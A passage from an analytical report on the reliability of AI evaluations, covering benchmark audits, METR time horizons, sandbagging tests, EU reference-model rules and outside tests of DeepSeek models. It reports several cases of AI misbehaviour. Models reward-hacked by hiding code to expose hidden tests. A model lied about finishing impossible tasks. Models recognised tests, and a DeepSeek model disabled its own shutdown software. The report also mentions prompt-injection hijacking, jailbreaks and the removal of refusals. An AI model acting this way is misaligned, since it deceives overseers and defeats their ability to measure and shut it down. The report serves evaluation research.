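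- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the repair. In one of them, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- In 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
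- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 often failed them, and unfair tests cause failures, so the sample was bound to contain an unusually large share of unfair problems. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, 82 are known to be faulty, or 16.4%. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Since o3 solved those reliably, overly strict tests should be rare among them, but tests that accept incomplete fixes could be common.

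Even a 16.4% share of unfair problems matters when scores are high. Those 82 problems made little difference when models failed most of the 500, but a model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, so unfair tests could account for most of its failures.

*Contamination*, meaning that a model has seen the tasks or answers before the test, pushed scores up instead of down. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its chain of thought roughly when the real software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, and Google's model did so from a problem's ID alone. Memory may not explain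 all 31 of GPT-5.2's solutions, but together they account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. Its checks had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, but it reported no comparable audit of Pro's tests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched to Pro for its public dashboard to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

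OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led to the withdrawal. An automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks, and each flagged task then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). The faults again included overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions. Some descriptions also pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests checked so little that incomplete repairs passed. The engineers found that last fault more than twice as often as the agents did.

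These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, so they should be compared with Verified's 16.4%, not its 59.4%. By that measure, Pro had a larger share of known faulty tasks than the benchmark it was supposed to replace. The comparison is rough, though, because an audit of problems that models often fail will miss most tests that are too easy.

Pro's scores also gave reason for doubt. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but if no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been between 66% and 73%. Models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, because weak tests accepted incomplete work or because the models guessed or remembered requirements missing from the description. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI acted, and that OpenAI named no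 replacement.

OpenAI competes with other developers on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But it published worked examples from Verified that anyone can check against the original code, and it found contamination in its own model as well as in its rivals' models.

The audits discredit both benchmarks as measures of the best current models. They also cast doubt on other benchmarks built from the history of software projects. Programmers wrote those tests to check a particular change, often after long discussion that the model never sees. Tests that specialists write from scratch for AI models can avoid this weakness. A developer that used Pro scores in a safety decision and kept the result for each task can rescore the model on the sound tasks and see whether the decision would change.

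### Cheating and the length of task a model can do

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a six-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert six hours, however long the model itself takes.

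A model can inflate this number by *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. The fault discredited one score, but METR looked for the problem and corrected it, which counts in its favour as an evaluator.

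The correction was harder for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June report on the model, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

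| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts. None of these is clearly the true rate. The 30% figure may be too low because the model might have been able to solve some of the four tasks honestly, and the 70% figure may be too high because cheating is a different skill from doing the work. Discarding the attempts helps only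 if the model cheated on a typical mix of tasks. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates and much of the interval around the lowest are above that limit. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks. The conclusion may well be right, but a relying party should not treat it as a finding from METR's own test, or as fully independent of OpenAI.

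METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Cheating on this scale weakens the evidence from any automatically scored test of long tasks when the model is prone to shortcuts and nobody has read the attempts. It does not undo METR's estimates for earlier models, because METR flags suspicious runs by software and by hand and has several people check them. But this process takes at least one to two weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July that some testers were getting days with a model before release, down from weeks. An evaluator with a few days might have had only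 the uncorrected figure of 13 hours to report for GPT-5.4.

### Scores that keep rising with effort

A low score may mean only that the evaluator stopped the test early. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. The institute reported the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

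A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the model solved 66.7% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks when it had one attempt at each, and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. At that 10% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the real chance could be much higher or lower. OpenAI recommends that evaluators also report the expected cost of each success, since an attacker with enough money can keep trying.

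The harness has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's own simulated attacks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available as the task grew longer. With a simpler harness, evaluators would have measured weaker performance. The harness also matters when testing safeguards. For its tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards, experts at the AI Security Institute used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the same bypass repeatedly over long exchanges. A test with single prompts would have supported only the claim that the safeguards resist single prompts.

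Comparing models requires a fixed test setup, because otherwise a change in score may come from the test rather than the model. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and test software, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR disclosed the change and retested models under the new setup. A standard harness is suitable for comparing models but can understate what a particular model could do with better tools.

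A score obtained with too little effort accurately shows what the model did with that budget and harness, but it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If scores were still rising at the limit, the test is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. A high score does not have this problem, since more effort would only have raised it.

### Tests that the model recognises

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. In one test, the context gave the model a reason to score below 50%, because a high score might lead its developers to remove the skill or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any of a group of related tasks.

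But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples with the incentive that the model thought someone was testing its alignment. In some of these samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". The rate was 0% in the comparison condition, which lacked the incentive. The incentive seems to have alerted the model to the test, which is a problem because a sandbagging test needs an incentive.

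Part of the reassuring result still holds. The model answered correctly, so the test did not understate its knowledge. The model also did not sandbag noticeably in the other 48% of samples. If the two figures cover the same samples, the model was right in more than 99% of that group, even if every wrong answer fell there. The result does not show whether the model had suspicions it did not express, or whether it would behave as well outside a test.

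An experiment on o3 suggests that such suspicions can change behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that when researchers removed passages about being in an evaluation from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions, such as concealing information from users, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspicion made o3 behave better, so ordinary test results would have been too favourable. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as with the Claude models that attacked real companies while treating them as part of an exercise. A relying party therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a standard amount from test scores.

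Bad test results are harder to dismiss. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. If models usually behave better when they suspect they are being tested, the rate in ordinary use might be even higher. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

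OpenAI reported that 16% of Apollo's samples from GPT-5.6 Sol contained statements of awareness of being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether this fall is good news, because the newer model may suspect tests less often or may just express the suspicion less. In one sandbagging test, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. The 43% for GPT-5.5 is about twice the overall 22.1% in that model's own system card, so such rates are comparable between reports only if the samples and the scoring match.

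*Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, states that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6" but gives no reason. Commentary on the model's system card attributes the decision to evaluation awareness so strong that Apollo could not get meaningful results. A relying party should count this as a missing assessment, not as a pass. High awareness has not always led to this outcome. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever seen in Meta's Muse Spark and still published that finding.

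Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview, and found that some forms of misbehaviour increased. Few outsiders can run this kind of test. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity also suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed awareness in only 0.8%. Apollo uses these results to argue that evaluators should get the model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to retrain the model and read its internal activity, and any tool the developer uses to suppress awareness. It also argues that outsiders should get access equivalent to what the developer used in its own tests, unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

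Apollo would benefit from this access, but the evidence supports its main point, because outsiders could not have run these experiments through an ordinary connection to the model. Apollo also claims that evaluators must assume awareness materially affects *any* test run without inside access. That is too broad, because a model that solves a hard hacking task has shown the skill whether or not it suspected a test. Evaluation awareness casts doubt on a narrower but important class of results, namely good behaviour and low capability scores from models that can recognise tests, when evaluators have seen only the models' outputs. It is not a reason to doubt Apollo's competence, since Apollo itself reported the problem.

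### What a report should disclose

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, distinguishes three claims that an evaluation might support: that a model has or lacks a capability, that safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, or that one model outperforms another. It then lists what standards for third-party reports should require, subject to security and confidentiality:

- **The claim** that the evaluation supports.
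- **The content**, in enough detail for readers to see which skills or behaviours the tasks test.
- **The tested system**, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- **The budget** in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost of each success where that applies.
- **The elicitation methods**, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
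- **The validity checks** for reward hacking, evaluation awareness, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases affected the score.

With these details, a reader could have spotted most of the problems in METR's and Apollo's results. A report that gives GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon as 11.3 hours without the scoring rule omits the most important fact about that figure. If a report omits the budget, a relying party can still use a low score as a lower bound, but it should ask the evaluator for the budget before treating the score as evidence of safety.

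OpenAI's own models are evaluated, and parts of the guidance reflect that. Some of the advice runs against the company's interest, since better elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous. But the playbook also recommends running OpenAI's models at least once in Codex, an OpenAI product, and it leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, the subject of much of Apollo's work. Its list omits who paid for the evaluation, what access the developer refused and whether the developer could block publication. METR disclosed OpenAI's power over publication at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report, and a relying party needs that information as much as the token budget.

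Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require more than disclosure. Developers would have to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Without an adequate justification, nobody could use a test result to argue that a model is safe, and regulators could halt development. Developers would therefore have to show that their evaluations are sound, which is now presumed. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, particularly for models that might cause harm on their own initiative, so a strict version of the rule could stop most work on advanced models. The case for the rule is strongest where a developer cites a low score or good behaviour as its main reason for leaving out a safeguard.

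## Relying on the original developer's assessment of a model

A test result describes one version of one model, but companies often want to apply the result to another. A developer may adapt a model that someone else built and assessed, or a bank may use a model for work its maker never tested it on. Both save money if they can treat the original assessment as still valid. The European Union has detailed rules for developers who adapt someone else's model, while the bank depends largely on what the model's maker discloses.

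### Europe's test for a similar model

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk* (a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models). A voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, gives providers one way to show they comply. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

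Signatories normally need independent external evaluators to test a new model for these risks. They may skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", which can be their own or another company's. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for biological weapons and fail for cyberattacks. Appendix 2 of the Code sets three conditions for the reference model:

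1. It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed a full assessment under the Code that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, has received the report.
2. The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and the actions open to it.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

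Under the Code, a signatory counts as having sufficient visibility into a reference model it built itself. For another company's model, it counts as having sufficient visibility only if it has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the model's parameters. The rule therefore lets a signatory avoid repeating an assessment it could do itself, but the signatory can't use the rule to make up for missing information.

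The first condition admits older models on their date alone, so DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, meets it without any assessment. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The American comparison models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under the Code, that finding would count against R1-0528 mainly through the third condition, and a company could argue that the model was too weak for its compliance with malicious requests to matter.

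Once a signatory has a reference model, it compares the new model with it. The new model qualifies if the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, it scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no known difference between the models is likely to raise the risk materially. The signatory may ignore a negligible margin of error and small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Here too, the model doesn't qualify if there are other reasonable grounds for concern.

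The signatory must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin. The margin matters because a benchmark with broken tasks or too small a budget can make a stronger model look no better than the reference.

### What the exemption removes, and how a company loses it

A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation under Appendix 3.5 for the risk in question. After release, the company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company no longer has to update the AI Office every six months. It may also stop publishing a summary of its safety report, in which case its customers lose that information as well as the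 outside check.

The company must still identify risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report that justifies both the choice of reference model and the comparison. The other exemption in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, for companies that search early but fail to find a qualified evaluator, is stricter. Those companies must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

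"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof that a model is dangerous. Appendix 2 doesn't list examples, but Samwald and colleagues give some in a neighbouring rule on when a company must update its safety report. They include further training, new tools, a change in how the model is used, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that the original tests predicted its real behaviour poorly. The same kinds of evidence could reasonably end a model's status as a reference. The company that benefits from the exemption makes the first judgement, though the AI Office can examine its reasons.

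If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or to do everything it had skipped. Even during those six months, a separate rule requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where that is necessary to keep the risk acceptable. The company must also update its safety report within a reasonable time.

### An adapted open-weight model

Suppose a software company downloads Model A, an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can obtain. A's developer has signed the Code, completed its assessment and reported to the AI Office. The company trains A further on programming and calls the result Model B. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so assume that the change is large enough to make the company the provider of a new model with systemic risk.

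The company has A's parameters but not its developer's unpublished test results or a full account of its training data, so it can't assume it has sufficient visibility into A. It asks A's developer for the missing documents, receives most of them, and widens its safety margin to allow for the ones it didn't get.

On a hacking benchmark, A solves 40% of the tasks and B solves 55%. B is plainly more capable, so the company needs external evaluators for cyberattack risk. On a biology benchmark of 400 questions, A scores 61% and B scores 60%, but B could still be more capable. If the company treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from B scoring about 8 points lower than A to 6 points higher. If the company had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of at most 2 points, it would need about 2,000 questions with the same scores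 to show that B qualifies.

The company must also compare the two models' safeguards. Training a model on new material can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the material has nothing to do with biology. If B answers questions about pathogens that A refused, equal knowledge scores don't mean B is as safe as A.

Suppose B passes on biology after all, and the company releases it without an external biological evaluation. On 1 March, outside researchers show that A can give far more help with pathogens than its developer had measured. A can no longer serve as the reference, and the company has until 1 September to find another reference or complete the evaluation it skipped. It must reconsider much sooner whether B is safe to leave on sale, because B started from the same parameters.

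The safety chapter mentions agreements to share information with companies that modify a model, but it doesn't expressly require A's developer to warn them of such a discovery. A company that adapts another's model should therefore get a promise of such warnings in its licence or a separate contract.

### What the model's provider has to tell its customers

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that builds someone else's model into a product has a right to some documentation. The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice requires signatories to publish contact details for requests and to supply the documents, with any necessary clarifications, within 14 days unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists what the standard form covers: the model's name and version, licence, technical specifications, intended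 uses, the software and hardware it works with, training method and data, and energy use.

That list does not include safety test results. The AI Office receives more information, including every relevant evaluation result, a description of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Customers may get a published summary, but the signatory has to produce one only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details. A deployer who wants to know which version the evaluators tested, and with which safeguards, usually has to ask for that information in the contract.

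The documentation duty also exempts providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk. It benefits companies that build AI systems, but a hospital that buys a finished product depends on what the product's maker passes on, and may not know which model it uses. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

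### Changes that take a model outside the evaluation boundary

Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer, a model family or a brand. It shouldn't transfer automatically to another workflow, customer base, jurisdiction or group of users. Tests of DeepSeek's models show how quickly a finding can go out of date or fail to apply.

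A new version of a model can reverse an earlier result. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. The following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. A deployer who had ruled out DeepSeek on cost would have had to reconsider within a year.

*Further training* can improve a model's behaviour or remove its safeguards. A San Francisco company, CTGT, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a method known as distillation. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that, when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence for them, while the new model described the evidence.

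Giving a model tools creates new ways for it to fail. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails or documents could hijack an AI agent, and DeepSeek's V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases, while GPT-5 never did. A chatbot without access to email can't fail this way, so a clean report on the chatbot is little evidence that an agent built from the same model is safe.

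An evaluation may not apply to a new group of users, even if the software is unchanged. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. A company that tested the model only in English and then offered it to Chinese speakers would have underestimated the problem by more than half.

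*Removing safeguards* is the largest change, and with an open-weight model it can happen without the developer's knowledge. Someone who runs the model on their own servers can leave out the filters around it or edit its parameters so that it stops refusing requests (*abliteration*). The results of the developer's safeguard tests no longer apply to the model in use.

### DeepSeek's claims and the outside tests

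Deployers of Chinese models often have no safety results from the developer to rely on. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only 9 by launch. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) stresses that a missing result doesn't prove a missing test. SemiAnalysis also counted strictly and didn't credit a flagship model's results to its smaller or later versions. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this general statement gives deployers no result to check.

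DeepSeek does publish capability scores, and CAISI (2026) compared its own results with them in a report on V4 Pro released on 1 May. It ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. It had chosen the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly, and two of them contained tasks that were not public. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to rule out errors in its own setup. Six of the nine results show the pattern:

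| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| PortBench (coding, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

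DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two results could differ even if DeepSeek reported all its scores accurately. The score that CAISI reproduced supported its stated claim, but DeepSeek had selected benchmarks on which V4 Pro did well, and those couldn't show that it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in general.

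CAISI calculated the eight-month figure with a statistical method from school testing. The method gives each model one ability score and each task one difficulty score, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of success, so on a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four.

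However, a single ability score hides large differences between fields. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it badly in hacking. The average lag of eight months would be of little use to a deployer that wants help with calculations, and someone worried about cyberattacks would want to see the hacking result separately. CAISI estimated that result from only a subset of tasks and capped the effort allowed on each, so it is better read as a lower bound. CAISI also used SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had published its audit of the benchmark's faulty tasks in February.

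Critics have also questioned CAISI's choice of comparisons and its neutrality. Cybernews objected that the 2025 cost finding compared the very large V3.1 only with the much smaller GPT-5-mini, a pairing CAISI had justified by saying the two models performed similarly. The concern about neutrality is harder to dismiss because CAISI, though independent of DeepSeek, is part of a government that wants American companies to win. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" when the 2025 report came out.

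Several facts count against the idea that CAISI was simply biased. It fixed its benchmarks in advance and credited DeepSeek with lower costs in its 2026 report. Anyone can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute did its own analysis of open-weight models, including V4 Pro, and found that their gap in hacking ability had shrunk during 2026. This is compatible with CAISI's finding, since the gap could have shrunk and still be wide.

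DeepSeek has also updated the model since the May report. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the best Chinese score on the LiveBench benchmark was 81.1, within 3% of Anthropic's 83.4. LiveBench measures different skills from CAISI's tests, so this result doesn't refute the May finding, but a deployer choosing V4.1 Flash can't assume the May scores apply to it.

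CAISI's May report covered capability and cost but not safeguards. Two groups in China have since tested newer versions for safety. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several respects. But in 39% of tests, when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. A deployer can use this result by adding the instruction and testing whether it works in its own product.

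Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, and it warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests. It tested through DeepSeek's public service from 4 to 25 October, and this version of the model came out partway through, on 17 October. The earlier runs presumably covered the older models used for comparison, but a relying party should confirm which version produced each figure.

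DeepSeek commissioned the other assessment, which covered a version called V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the fee didn't depend on the outcome. These terms give the evaluator more freedom to publish than several American developers have offered theirs.

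Outside testing can't settle every concern. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Some officials fear hidden backdoors that would send users' data abroad, but Semafor notes that there has never been solid evidence of this. A general suspicion like this is a reason to limit what the model can reach on a company's network, but it isn't evidence that a particular test result is wrong.

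### Results with and without safeguards

*Model-level* safeguards are the refusals a model learned in training. *System-level* safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, run outside the model on the provider's servers. Evaluators can test a model with system-level safeguards off, as is usual in hacking tests, or on, as ordinary users would encounter it.

Reporting a model's results only with safeguards, or only without them, can mislead readers. Suppose two models each answer 4% of dangerous requests with all their safeguards in place, but without them the first usefully answers 80% and the second 20%. They look equally safe as products, but the first depends far more on its safeguards and would be much more dangerous if someone removed them. If a report gave only the figures measured without safeguards, readers would overestimate the danger from both products as sold.

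The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how a comparison between models can be misread. In the 32-step network attack that the AI Security Institute had also used on GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are therefore a fair comparison of ability, but they don't show which product would help a criminal more.

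CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports both kinds of test. It includes DeepSeek V4 for comparison and is the closest thing to a safeguards result for that model. In the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' filters on and ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a company would on its own servers. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results to compare with CAISI's.

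The result also depended on how the testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack. If a developer published only the first result, its report would be accurate but would leave out the more serious problem.

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that the companies' online services might give different results, especially on safeguards. Fangcun tested DeepSeek through its online service. A company that runs DeepSeek on its own machines should therefore give more weight to CAISI's evaluation, while a customer of the online service should give more weight to Fangcun's. Neither evaluation covers an abliterated model, which has been modified to stop it from refusing requests. CAISI kept the model-level safeguards active throughout,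 so its safeguard scores for open-weight models are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

The European Code requires developers to report to the AI Office how a model's risks when its safeguards are in place compare with its risks when evaluators have fully drawn out its abilities. The form for customers has no heading for such a comparison, although customers who change the safeguards need it most.

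### Carrying a finding over or testing again

The Code and Kalkar and colleagues take fairly similar positions on reusing assessments. The Code's stated aim is that companies "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate", but a company must show that a new model is similar before it can reuse findings from another model. Kalkar and colleagues say that findings should never carry over automatically, but they don't want an independent review of every use. They give the example of one model that drafts emails and also screens job applicants, and suggest that only the screening may warrant an independent review.

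The main difference is that the Code compares models, while Kalkar and colleagues compare services. A company can meet much of the Code's test with benchmark scores. Under Kalkar and colleagues' approach, a model with the same parameters can need a fresh review when the users or the consequences change. Comparing models is sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes largely from what the model can do, but it misses most of what could go wrong in hiring or medical advice.

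People also too readily apply bad findings about one model to every model from the same country. An August 2026 article in Just Security cites five CAISI reports and calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", but CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. In October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, point out that it is unclear how the order applies to fine-tuned models or to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. CTGT's experiment suggests that such models can behave quite differently from the original.

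A company that adapts a model can rely on some findings about the original more than others. If evaluators showed that the original can write working attack code, the company should assume that its adapted version can too, unless it has evidence to the contrary. A finding of low ability is safer to reuse when the adaptation added no relevant skills or tools. Findings about refusals, hijacking and obedience to shutdown commands are the least safe to reuse, because a small amount of training or a changed instruction can alter how the model behaves.

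Those last tests are also among the easier ones to repeat. CAISI's test of hacking refusals has only 30 requests, and a deployer could write a similar set for its own product and run it after every change. But even if the model refuses all 30, the true rate at which it answers such requests could be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

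## Mutual trust between European courts

A court in the European Union must usually trust the courts of other member states without checking for itself, whereas a company that adapts another developer's model can repeat a test it doubts. When a German court receives an arrest warrant from Hungary, EU law requires it to presume that Hungary respects the suspect's fundamental rights and to hand the suspect over.

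The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in Opinion 2/13 of December 2014 that each member state must treat all the others as complying with EU law, and with fundamental rights in particular, "save in exceptional circumstances". *The Systemic and the Particular in European Law* (Mancano, 2023) explains that member states therefore may not check each other's compliance in every case, and may not demand more protection from another state than EU law requires.

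The opinion was about whether the EU could join the European Convention on Human Rights. Every member state already belongs to this treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it. The Court of Justice refused to approve the accession agreement, partly because the Convention would have required member states to check on each other even where EU law obliged them to trust each other.

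### Open borders and fast surrender

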